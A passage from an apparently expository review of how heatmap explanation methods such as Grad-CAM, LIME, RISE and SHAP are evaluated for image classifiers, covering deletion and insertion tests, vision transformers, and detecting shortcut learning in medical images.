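| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 |
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 |

Both methods clearly beat the random order, which is good evidence that the highlighted areas mattered to the network. But random order is a weak baseline because it removes scattered pixels, while a heatmap removes whole patches, which may disrupt an image more. A smooth patch placed in the middle of every image would have been a harder comparison.

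Grad-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM++ when Ahmed and Syfullah used each heatmap as a mask on the image. The network's confidence dropped by 54 per cent on average with Grad-CAM and by 97 per cent with Grad-CAM++. They attribute this to Grad-CAM++ highlighting only the fingers when the network used the whole hand. That may be right, though this test tends to favour larger heatmaps because they leave more of the image visible.

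The two scores can also rank methods differently on a real network. When Dekdegue and colleagues compared methods on a ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM had a better deletion score than Score-CAM (18.2 per cent against 21.1) but a worse insertion score (61.2 per cent against 64.9).

### How the fill value changes the winner

Deletion and insertion are perturbation tests, so their results depend on the fill value. Occlusion with a black fill can also rank pixels differently from plain gradients. Suppose a model's input has two pixels with values 1 and 4 and weights 3 and 1, so they contribute 3 and 4 to a total score of 7. Occlusion ranks the second pixel first because it contributes more, while gradients rank the first pixel first because its weight is larger.

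| How the test removes a pixel | Deletion score, occlusion's order | Deletion score, gradient order | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to 0 | (7 + 3 + 0) / 3 = 3.3 | (7 + 4 + 0) / 3 = 3.7 | Occlusion |
| Lower it by 1 | (7 + 6 + 3) / 3 = 5.3 | (7 + 4 + 3) / 3 = 4.7 | Plain gradients |

*Back to the Baseline* generalises this to all linear models. With a black fill, occlusion, RISE, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input get the best deletion scores. The paper concludes that plain gradients and SmoothGrad score best with random noise. The published proof adds positive noise to the pixels, which would raise the score wherever a weight is positive. The result holds if the noise lowers pixel values instead, as in the table. Whether the noise raises or lowers pixel values, the best deletion order doesn't depend on the original values if the noise has the same average for every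 pixel.

Occlusion and RISE usually hide regions with a constant fill such as black or grey. A deletion test with a black fill repeats much the same operation, which gives these methods an advantage unrelated to how the network treats natural images.

In one of the most thorough recent comparisons on a real network, the same paper tested more than 15 methods on a ResNet50 with more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Some of the methods use gradients, and others use only the network's outputs. The methods' ranking on the deletion test depended so much on what replaced the deleted parts of each image that a researcher could choose a fill to make a favoured method look good.

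The insertion ranking was more stable, but 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network was trained on. The test starts with an image that is all fill, so a heatmap scores higher the faster it makes the image look normal again. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, as Dekdegue and colleagues do for their overall ranking, doesn't solve the problem, because the difference also depends on the fill.

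None of the standard fills removed information well while keeping the images natural. For most of them, the network still confidently predicted some class when the fill covered the entire image. The paper instead computes a fill for each network by searching for an image that produces only zeros just before the last layer. This fill balanced the two goals better, but computing it requires access to the network's internals, so someone who can only send images to a vendor's system couldn't use it, even to test a black-box method.

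### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

A method can also do well on these tests by optimising the quantity they measure. TRACE, the search method from Gu and colleagues, finds regions that give a high output on their own, and the insertion score averages this output over a growing set of regions. In one example, a language model wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a picture, and starting the search from a set found by TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889.

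This is an advantage for a user who wants the smallest part of an image that reproduces the network's answer. But even if TRACE beats Grad-CAM on insertion, that doesn't show that Grad-CAM misrepresents the network, because Grad-CAM doesn't search for the smallest such part.

Dekdegue and colleagues' Fusion-CAM has a similar advantage. It weights Grad-CAM and Score-CAM heatmaps by the network's output when each is used to mask the image. In a test that also masks the image with the heatmap, confidence fell by an average of 13.3 per cent for Fusion-CAM, 20.1 per cent for Score-CAM and 26.3 per cent for Grad-CAM.

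Fusion-CAM also treats agreement as a sign of reliability. Where its two input maps have similar values, it keeps the larger value, and where they differ, it shifts the result towards their average. But methods can agree because they share a fault. On the masked VGG described earlier, both Grad-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted the strip that the network couldn't see, so their agreement was no evidence that the strip mattered.

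### Finding out why two heatmaps disagree

On the masked VGG, a small occlusion square would leave the unseen strip blank while Grad-CAM colours it, so Grad-CAM is wrong. In the three-region example, occlusion and Shapley values disagree about regions A and B, yet neither is wrong, because they measure different things. With an ordinary network, a user doesn't know in advance which kind of disagreement it is, but the following steps can help:

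1. **Make the heatmaps comparable.** Explain the same class and, if possible, the raw class score with both methods. Hiding a cat can raise the probability of "dog" without changing the score for "dog". Average both heatmaps over the same regions and compare the top few.
2. **Repeat the black-box method.** Use new random samples and then a different fill. If two LIME heatmaps differ from each other as much as they differ from Grad-CAM, sampling noise or the fill may explain the disagreement.
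3. **Hide the disputed regions.** Hide the region that only Grad-CAM highlights, then the region that only LIME highlights, then both. Try at least two fills, and hide other regions of the same size for comparison.
4. **Check Grad-CAM for known faults.** If hiding its region has no effect, compute HiResCAM at the same layer. If the colour disappears, averaging the gradients probably caused it. If it remains, the feature maps may be out of line with the image.

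The third step is the most informative. Suppose the score for a photograph of a dog is 9, Grad-CAM highlights the face and LIME highlights the body. These are some possible results:

| Face hidden | Body hidden | Both hidden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 3 | The network relied on the face, and LIME's heatmap is misleading |
| 9 | 3 | 3 | The network relied on the body, and Grad-CAM's heatmap is misleading |
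| 9 | 9 | 3 | Either part was enough, and both heatmaps show real evidence |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | The network needed both parts, and each heatmap shows only one |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | Neither part was necessary, and there is enough evidence elsewhere |

Without the third column, which hides both regions, a user couldn't tell whether the network recognises the dog by either part alone or by the grass behind it.

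This step is itself a perturbation test, so it could unfairly favour LIME. If the results change with the fill, the user can replace the face with one from a photograph of another breed, which looks more natural than a grey patch. This replacement tests something slightly different, namely whether the network uses the face to distinguish the two breeds.

A hospital that receives predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps from a vendor can carry out the first three steps if the vendor's system accepts altered images. The hospital may discover that a highlighted region had no effect on the prediction, but only someone with access to the network can find out why Grad-CAM highlighted it.

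## One method applied to several architectures

One advantage of model-agnostic methods, according to Ribeiro and colleagues, is that a developer can explain two models in the same terms and compare them. Selvaraju and colleagues tried such a comparison with methods that need access to a network's internals.

### The AlexNet and VGG-16 trust study

The researchers trained AlexNet and VGG-16 further on the PASCAL photographs. VGG-16 was the better classifier, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against 69.20 for AlexNet. This measure is high when a classifier ranks photographs that contain an object above those that don't. The researchers kept only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They then showed 54 online workers one map from each network, along with the predicted class, and asked which network seemed more reliable. A score of 2 meant VGG-16 seemed clearly more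 reliable, 1 meant it seemed slightly more reliable, and 0 meant the two seemed equal. Negative scores meant AlexNet seemed more reliable.

VGG-16 got an average score of 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the maps help people trust the network that generalises better.

The score for Guided Backpropagation makes this doubtful. Its maps were enough to give VGG-16 most of its lead, even though they depend little on what a network has learned, at least for ordinary photographs. In another experiment from the same paper, 43 workers saw a map for one of two objects in a photograph and had to name the object. With Guided Backpropagation, they were right 44 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

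The workers may have preferred VGG-16 because its maps looked sharper. AlexNet's first layer applies 11×11-pixel filters at four-pixel steps, while VGG-16 applies 3×3-pixel filters at one-pixel steps, so Guided Backpropagation can probably reproduce finer detail through VGG-16, even if the network is untrained. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) describes most gradient-based methods as mainly edge detectors. That description fits these maps quite well, but it is too strong for Grad-CAM and plain gradients, which passed the randomisation tests.

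Guided Grad-CAM's extra 0.27 could come from real evidence about the class or from a cleaner picture, since multiplying by a Grad-CAM heatmap removes much of the background. The study had only one pair of networks, and the more accurate one also had the finer filters. Adding a VGG-16 from early in its training would have helped tell these explanations apart. If workers had still preferred it to a fully trained AlexNet, they would have been judging the look of the maps.

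### Ninety model states and two explanation methods

In *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training as well as the architecture. They trained VGG16, ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t, a newer convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers, on subsets of ImageNet with 80 classes each. For three of the subsets, they saved every network at ten stages of training, with accuracies from about 10 to 80 per cent. This gave 90 model states, though they came from only nine training runs.

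They explained each state with Grad-CAM and with CRAFT, a method that looks for recurring patterns, or concepts, in a network's feature maps. CRAFT arranges feature-map values from many images in a table A, with a row for each piece of an image and a column for each feature map. It then approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

A ≈ U · W

Each row of W is a concept, a combination of feature maps that tend to be active together, perhaps wherever there is fur. U records how strongly each concept is present in each piece. CRAFT ranks the concepts by varying their strengths and calculating how much of the resulting variation in the output each one accounts for. It can also split a concept into narrower ones. The user gets a heatmap and an importance score for each concept.

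Göller and colleagues tested CRAFT's faithfulness by removing the most important concepts and measuring the effect on the output, and by retraining networks without those concepts. On both tests, CRAFT's scores rose with accuracy for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-t but stayed low for VGG16.

Grad-CAM was tested with Faithfulness Correlation, which removes sets of pixels and checks whether the output changes most when the heatmap gives those pixels high scores. The results had no consistent trend with accuracy on any of the three architectures, and neither did CRAFT's on the same test. The paper's conclusion that more complex architectures give more faithful explanations therefore rests on CRAFT.

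The lack of a trend may be due to the test. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, used Faithfulness Correlation to score 13 explanation methods across eight networks. All the average scores lay between -0.072 and 0.085, while scores for single images had a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25. At the settings they used, the scores did not distinguish any of the methods from one another.

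The results on stability were clearer. Göller and colleagues added slight noise to the images and measured how much the explanations changed. With Grad-CAM, VGG16's heatmaps changed the most and ConvNeXt-t's the least. With CRAFT, the order was reversed at high accuracy. A developer could not determine from either result alone which network has the more stable explanations. ResNet50's Grad-CAM heatmaps became more sensitive to noise as the network grew more accurate, although the paper's abstract reports the opposite.

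Grad-CAM's highlights were most concentrated for VGG16, but the networks differ in ways that affect the method. For an image 512 pixels wide, VGG16's last feature maps have 32 by 32 cells, while the other two networks' maps have 16 by 16, so VGG16's heatmaps can have smaller highlights. VGG16 may also do badly on some tests because Grad-CAM works less well with its several fully connected layers than with ResNet50's single linear layer.

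### RISE as a control in industrial inspection

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* tried to separate the effect of the network from that of the explanation method. Its researchers trained four networks to recognise defect patterns in 64-by-64-pixel maps of silicon wafers. Two were convolutional and two were transformers, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny.

Each network was first paired with a method that suited it, attention rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for the other three. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributes to the answer. RISE, which needs only the network's outputs for randomly masked images, was then used on all four. The table gives deletion scores for 198 wafers, and lower scores are better.

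| Network | Paired method | Paired method's score | RISE | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 with attention modules | Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.498 |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.508 |
| Swin-Tiny | Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.096 | 0.475 |
| ViT-Tiny | Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.480 |

With RISE, the range shrinks from 0.221–0.544 to 0.091–0.130, so most of the gap came from the explanation methods. The results from the paired methods are therefore weak evidence that ViT-Tiny relies on a few pixels and the other networks don't. ViT-Tiny was the least accurate of the four, but this doesn't explain its lead, which remained when the researchers kept only the 140 wafers that all four networks had classified correctly.

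Deletion scores from different networks aren't automatically comparable because some networks give more confident outputs than others, as Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) point out in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*. If removing the same pixels takes one network's output from 0.9 to 0.5 to 0.1 and another's from 0.6 to 0.35 to 0.1, the average outputs are 0.5 and 0.35, although both networks lose half of their total drop at each step. The paper therefore rescales each curve to run from 0 to 1, which gives both networks a score of 0.5. The wafer audit used unscaled scores, but removing pixels in random order gave nearly the same result on all four networks, so differences in confidence probably explain little of the gap.

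Grad-CAM did about as well as random order on the two convolutional networks, but the small images put it at a disadvantage. Swin-Tiny's last grid had only 2 by 2 cells, and standard versions of ResNet18 and DenseNet121 shrink a 64-pixel image by the same factor. A heatmap with four cells is too coarse to trace a scratch. On ResNet18, Grad-CAM highlighted the upper left of nearly every wafer, whatever the defect. These results are weak evidence of how Grad-CAM performs on larger images.

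The test also favoured RISE, because both RISE and the deletion test replace pixels with zeros. When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, attention rollout's score on ViT-Tiny rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and ResNet18 with Grad-CAM had the best score, 0.559. They didn't run the blur test with RISE, so it is unclear whether its four scores would have stayed close together.

RISE didn't have the same effect on a second dataset, MVTec AD, which contains photographs of manufactured objects with and without defects. Its deletion scores ranged from 0.656 to 0.938, and Grad-CAM had lower (better) scores on three of the four networks. On ResNet18, Grad-CAM scored 0.413 and RISE 0.886. Finer masks didn't solve the problem. The researchers suggest that these networks had learned very different features from earlier training on ImageNet.

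A simpler reason may be that the networks kept predicting "defective" even with most of the object hidden, in which case random masks would reveal little. All the test photographs showed defective objects, and a blank patch can itself look like a defect. RISE's insertion scores, from a test that starts with a blank image, were also high, at 0.792 to 0.937.

### What a user must decide for a vision transformer

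Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on ViT-Tiny, close to the 0.480 for random order. A larger network of the same design, ViT-B/16, helps show why.

ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds a class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. In each of 12 layers, the tokens exchange information through attention. The classifier then uses only the class token.

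To get feature maps for Grad-CAM, a user sets the class token aside and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14-by-14 grid, in the order of their patches. Each token is a list of 768 numbers, and each position in the list gives one feature map. This works at any layer, but after several rounds of attention, a token's place in the grid shows only where it started, and the information it holds may come from elsewhere in the image.

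The user also has to choose the target layer. On a convolutional network, the usual choice is the last layer with a grid, but the output of a ViT's last layer doesn't work. Write F_k(i) for number k in patch token i. Grad-CAM's channel weight is:

α_k = (1/196) Σ_i ∂S/∂F_k(i) = 0

The classifier no longer uses the patch tokens, so changing them can't change the class score S. The weight is therefore zero and the heatmap is blank. Nishankar and colleagues instead used values from the start of the last layer, before its attention step passes information from the patches to the class token. This is also the standard method in pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used code library.

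Some users take the class token's gradient as the channel weight instead. This avoids a blank map even at the last output, but the map can be misleading there. Suppose the class token's gradient for one channel is 0.5 and a patch token has the value 4 in that channel. That channel then adds 2 to the patch's heatmap value, although changing the 4 would not change the score. Grad-CAM made the same kind of error when it coloured the strip that couldn't affect the masked VGG's output.

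The wafer audit applied Grad-CAM to ViT-Tiny's last layer, and the example heatmap it published is blank. A blank map ranks pixels no better than chance on any network, so the score of 0.492 may reflect the choice of target layer. The researchers treat the score as evidence that Grad-CAM is too far removed from how a ViT makes decisions, but to support that they would need to repeat the test at an earlier point in the layer.

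*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* shows how much these decisions matter. For one photograph of a terrier, it takes values from six places in each layer of ViT-B/16, applies both kinds of channel weight to each, and adds a map of raw attention, giving 13 maps per layer and 156 in total. Some maps highlight the dog, some highlight its surroundings, and some look almost like a negative of the dog. Middle layers often give more plausible maps than the last one, which would tempt an author to pick a layer by how its map looks.

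There is no agreed convention for adapting the method. Even the 26 papers that gave a basis for their choice drew on 13 versions of it. Another 17 cited only the code library, which provides an implementation but no argument for it.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on HiT, a transformer whose correct heatmap is known. In HiT, patches don't exchange information through attention, and the class score is a sum of contributions from the patches. Grad-CAM ran without difficulty but didn't recover these contributions. On ImageNet, a map of the contributions had an insertion score of 0.57, where higher is better, compared with 0.49 for Grad-CAM on the same network. HiT's readable structure came with lower accuracy, as it classified 75.0 per cent of images correctly and a comparable ordinary transformer classified 81.1 per cent.

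### Why Swin is an easier case

Swin is also a transformer, but its tokens exchange information only within small windows, which shift from layer to layer. It merges neighbouring tokens, so the grid shrinks in stages, much as in a convolutional network. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last grid has 7 by 7 cells. Swin has no class token to set aside. It averages the cells and feeds the result to a linear layer.

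CAM requires this ending. With it, Grad-CAM's map of the final grid, before negative values are removed, divides the score exactly among the cells. The map doesn't do this on VGG-16, one of the networks Grad-CAM's inventors used. Calling Grad-CAM "model class-specific", with convolutional networks as the class, would therefore exclude a transformer that suits the method better than VGG-16 does.

A cell in Swin's last grid can still contain information from outside the area it covers. The wafer results also show that an exact division may be of little use on a grid of only four cells.

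### A suitable grid and a misleading map

Nishankar and colleagues ran Grad-CAM on eight networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They checked whether the heatmap's highest point fell inside a box around the object, and how much of the heatmap's total value lay within the object's exact outline. These are four of the networks:

| Network | Grid | Highest point inside the box | Share of heatmap on the object |
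|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7 by 7 | 98% | 58% |
| ViT-B/16 | 14 by 14 | 93% | 56% |
| Swin-B | 7 by 7 | 100% | 51% |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 7 by 7 | 55% | 27% |
| Random map | – | 61% | 18% |

The boxes cover 59 per cent of the image on average, so it is easy to score well on the first measure. Swin-B has a perfect score, but only half of its heatmap's value falls on the object.

EfficientViT-B2 uses linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention, and has a grid of the same size as Swin-B's. The software gives no warning, but the heatmap's highest point lands on the object less often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues think this is because linear attention spreads information from the whole image to every cell. They found that EfficientViT's last feature maps varied much less from place to place than Swin's.

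Grad-CAM's map for EfficientViT-B2 is probably wrong. A heatmap that misses the object could be faithful if the network relied on the background, but occlusion and LIME suggest that it didn't. On the same photographs, the highest point lay inside the box 88 per cent of the time for occlusion and 90 per cent for LIME, so hiding the object evidently affected the network's output.

An explanation method's good result on one network is weak evidence that it will do well on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the box test on each network and compared the rankings. The average correlation between the rankings for two networks was 0.35, and for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was only 0.17. The networks also differed in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so architecture may not be the only cause.

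Grad-CAM runs on any network with values that have gradients and can be arranged in a grid. The map's meaning depends on how the network uses those values afterwards and on whether each cell still represents its own part of the image. If Grad-CAM highlights a dog's face on ResNet-50 and its body on ViT-B/16, the two networks may rely on different parts of the dog, or the method may work differently on each. Hiding the face and then the body from both networks can help distinguish these explanations.

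## Using heatmaps to find shortcuts: nurses, doctors and chest X-rays

Networks often learn shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training images but have no real connection to it. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a chest X-ray collection in which most images of COVID-19 patients come from one hospital and carry its watermark. A network could score well by recognising the watermark, and testing it on images from the same collection wouldn't reveal this.

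Many people use heatmaps to look for shortcuts. Selvaraju and colleagues gave an early example in the Grad-CAM paper.

### The network that looked at faces

VGG-16 was trained further to tell doctors from nurses, on the top 250 pictures for each class from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but classified only 82 per cent of the test images correctly. It mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors.

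The Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. Selvaraju and colleagues inferred that the network had learned a gender stereotype. The search results supported this, since 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. They added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, kept the number of images per class the same, and retrained the network. Accuracy rose to 90 per cent on a more balanced test set, and the new heatmaps highlighted a nurse's short sleeves and a doctor's white coat and stethoscope.

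The heatmaps showed only a location. The researchers, who could also see which people the network got wrong, proposed that gender was the reason. The image counts show that the shortcut was available, since the rule "men are doctors, women are nurses" would be right for about 85 per cent of such pictures. Retraining provides the strongest evidence, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and measured the effect.

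Still, if the test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the network can't have relied on gender alone, because it would then have scored 50 per cent rather than 82. The new training pictures probably also differed from the ones they replaced in clothing and background. Retraining on new pictures with the old gender ratio would have shown how much of the gain came from those differences.

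Selvaraju and colleagues add that the retrained network "looks at the right regions", which is a judgement about plausibility. Short sleeves could be another shortcut, because surgeons in scrubs also wear them.

### Why a face doesn't identify the reason

A heatmap may highlight a face for many reasons. The network may have responded to long hair, make-up, a smile, a nurse's cap or the identity of someone who appears in several training pictures.

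The coarse grid is part of the problem. A head 48 pixels wide covers about three by three cells of VGG-16's last feature maps, too few to separate hair from a cap. But even a perfectly sharp and faithful heatmap wouldn't solve the problem, because a person's expression, age and apparent gender all show in the same pixels.

To find the reason, a user can edit one feature and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. Suppose the network misclassifies a female doctor in a cap as a nurse, scoring "nurse" 3 points higher than "doctor". The table shows how this lead might change under three simple hypotheses.

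| Edit | If the network uses hair length | If it uses facial features | If it uses the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Shorten the hair | -1 | 3 | 3 |
| Replace the face with a man's | 3 | -1 | 3 |
| Remove the cap | 3 | 3 | -1 |

All three hypotheses predict nearly the same Grad-CAM heatmap. A real network would probably use a mixture, so several edits would each lower the lead a little. Retraining with more male nurses can't distinguish these cases as clearly, because it changes faces and hairstyles together.

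Editing software can leave traces that affect the network, so the user should also make an irrelevant edit for comparison, such as changing the colour of a wall, and repeat the test on many photographs. *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2023) argues that Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME aren't designed to reveal the exact markers a classifier uses. It instead uses counterfactual images, which are generated versions of a picture that change the classifier's answer. The user can compare the original with the generated version to see what had to change, though the generator may change several things at once.

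### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

In medicine, researchers often check a heatmap against an expert's outline of the disease. Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published a benchmark that does this in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Harvard Medical School summarises it in *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. The team tested seven methods (Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion) on chest X-rays with ten kinds of finding. Radiologists drew the reference outlines, and other radiologists marked the same images to show how well people agree.

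Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used the same outlines to test newly trained networks. For 520 findings, the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap was inside the outline 57.5 per cent of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1 per cent for ViT-B/16. When radiologists marked one representative point, it was inside the outline 88.8 per cent of the time.

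This test measures the network and the explanation method together, so a hospital can't tell from a low score which one is at fault. Even a faithful heatmap misses the outline if the network used something else. A high score is also ambiguous, because an unfaithful heatmap can highlight a diseased lung while the network relies on a watermark.

DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients can't explain its misses. The network may have used other evidence, or the heatmap's cells may not correspond closely enough to regions of the image. At the resolution Chapagai and colleagues used, the heatmap had only 10 by 10 cells, each 32 pixels wide.

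How often the heatmap is in the right place also depends on the finding. On images from the training hospital, the highest point of DenseNet-121's heatmap was inside the box for an enlarged heart 96.4 per cent of the time. On images from two hospitals in Hanoi, it was inside the box for thickening of the lung's lining 5.3 per cent of the time. A heart is large and always in roughly the same place, so even a heatmap that was the same for every patient could often hit it.

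### Heatmaps as reassurance

Medical papers often treat a sensible-looking heatmap as evidence that the network is sound. *Towards Transparent Diagnostics* (2026), on malaria, states that Grad-CAM "validates that the model is learning important clinically relevant features". *On the effects of emulated quantum layers on CNN performance and explainability* (2026) makes a similar claim for SHAP and LIME, which it prefers because they work on every architecture it compares. In a survey cited by Chaszczewicz (2023) in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, clinicians saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions.

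Chapagai and colleagues tested whether a sensible heatmap means a prediction is more likely to be right. They trained both networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them on X-rays from that hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. For each prediction, they divided the share of the heatmap inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. A value of 1 means the heatmap is no more concentrated on the chest than a uniform heatmap would be.

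The table shows how well different scores separated DenseNet-121's correct positive findings from its false alarms. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding has a higher score than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Score | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Grad-CAM's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
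| LIME's concentration on the chest | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |

SHAP's results were similar, at 0.454 for the training hospital and 0.556 for Hanoi. For the vision transformer, none of the three methods did much better than chance at any site. Chapagai and colleagues also combined Grad-CAM's concentration with the network's confidence, using a formula fitted at the training hospital, and could rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 at any site.

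The better result in Hanoi mostly disappeared when the types of finding were analyzed separately. It probably reflects which diseases the network reported there and how often it was wrong about each. A hospital that adopted the rule "trust heatmaps inside the chest" would be relying on that mix of diseases and error rates.

This study is also one of the few direct comparisons of model-specific and model-agnostic heatmaps on a practical task, and the model-agnostic ones had no clear advantage. However, only LIME was model-agnostic by the access definition, because the study estimated SHAP with a method that uses the network's gradients.

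Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding. Their measure is crude because it doesn't show whether a heatmap inside the chest highlights the correct lung. They didn't test how radiologists would use the heatmaps, but they cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

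*Deep neural network or dermatologist?* (2019) used Grad-CAM and Kernel SHAP on two skin-cancer networks that performed equally well overall. The heatmaps suggested that one network relied on the dark corners of the photographs. The paper proposes that users could treat a heatmap on an irrelevant region as a warning to ignore the prediction, but that a heatmap on the lesion doesn't yet justify trust. This is sensible if someone also checks the warning by cropping the corners, since Grad-CAM can highlight areas that the network didn't use.

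### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Selvaraju and colleagues had a familiar stereotype to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't suspect a particular shortcut.

The researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or blurred the background. They added the same feature to test images that the network had assigned to other classes. If the network's prediction switched to the class with the shortcut for more than 85 per cent of these images, the researchers counted the network as relying on the shortcut. For normal networks, the prediction switched for fewer than 10 per cent.

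They tested four kinds of pixel heatmap: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. They didn't test Grad-CAM or black-box heatmaps. The scores below are for the hand X-rays with the tag, and measure similarity by SSIM, where 1 means identical.

| Comparison | Plain gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, compared with an ideal map of the tag | 0.65 | 0.81 |
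| Shortcut network and normal network, both on ordinary images | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, compared with an ideal map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps marked the tag when it was present. The corresponding scores were only 0.21 and 0.13 for the blurred background, which has no distinct object for a heatmap to highlight.

The second row covers a user who has only ordinary images. Guided Backpropagation gave similar heatmaps for both networks, so they wouldn't alert the user to the shortcut. Plain gradients differed more, but this might not help, because a user normally has no shortcut-free network for comparison, and gradient maps from two normal networks may differ as much. In the third row, the heatmaps also marked the tag when the network didn't use it, which could cause false alarms.

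Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Shortcut network, warning |
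|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures containing the tag. Participants rejected the faulty network only when they used TCAV and had received a warning. The need for a warning makes sense, because users have to suspect the tag before they can collect examples of it.

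The heatmaps were of some use, since the median rating fell from 4 to 3 even without a warning. But a rating of 3 means undecided, so a hospital could still end up using the network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measures how much information explanations contain about a network's reliance on a shortcut, whether or not people can see it. Explanations often contained a lot of this information, but in forms that people couldn't notice. Software that compares many heatmaps might therefore detect shortcuts that a person looking at them one by one would miss.

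### Planted markers and Grad-CAM

Birchfield planted a shortcut to test Grad-CAM. Every training picture of a car had a white square of 5 by 5 pixels in the top left corner, and no picture of a cat did. On test images with the square, the highest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap landed on it every time, compared with 96 per cent of the time for pixel gradients. On images without the square, the highest point still landed in that corner 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for pixel gradients.

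This result is more encouraging than the 2022 study's, because the heatmap showed some sign of the shortcut even when the marker was absent. But a viewer who saw colour on an empty corner would have to guess that something was missing there. The marker was also an unusually easy case, because it was always in the same place and appeared in every training picture of one class.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a case where the test image contained no such clue. A network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch in the training images, then mistook a sheep without a patch for a cow. Grad-CAM can highlight only parts of the test image, so it couldn't show the patch. The paper's own method found it by looking for regions of the training images that influenced the prediction. This is only one example, but it shows that the explanation for a mistake may lie outside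 the misclassified image.

*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun et al., 2023) compared five post-hoc methods with Attri-Net, a network with built-in explanations, on chest X-rays with three kinds of planted shortcut. SHAP and Attri-Net did best and reliably exposed the faulty networks. SHAP's success shows that a post-hoc method can work well on visible shortcuts. This result doesn't contradict the user study, because researchers who plant a shortcut know what to look for.

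### From one heatmap to the whole network

People usually generalise beyond the image they are looking at. *ExSum* points out that someone who sees a heatmap highlighting a watermark concludes that the network will use the watermark in any image that has one. Concluding from a few sensible heatmaps that the network is sound is an even weaker inference. If a shortcut appears in 2 per cent of images, a user who inspects 20 random heatmaps has a 67 per cent chance of never seeing it.

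*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) also warns that heatmaps of individual predictions can't show that a network consistently avoids shortcuts. One remedy it describes is to group similar heatmaps automatically so that a person can inspect each group. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) instead divides images into meaningful segments and records each segment's average heatmap value in a table. This method exposed shortcuts that occurred in only a small share of images and barely affected accuracy. It would probably miss a blur, because a blur doesn't form its own segment.

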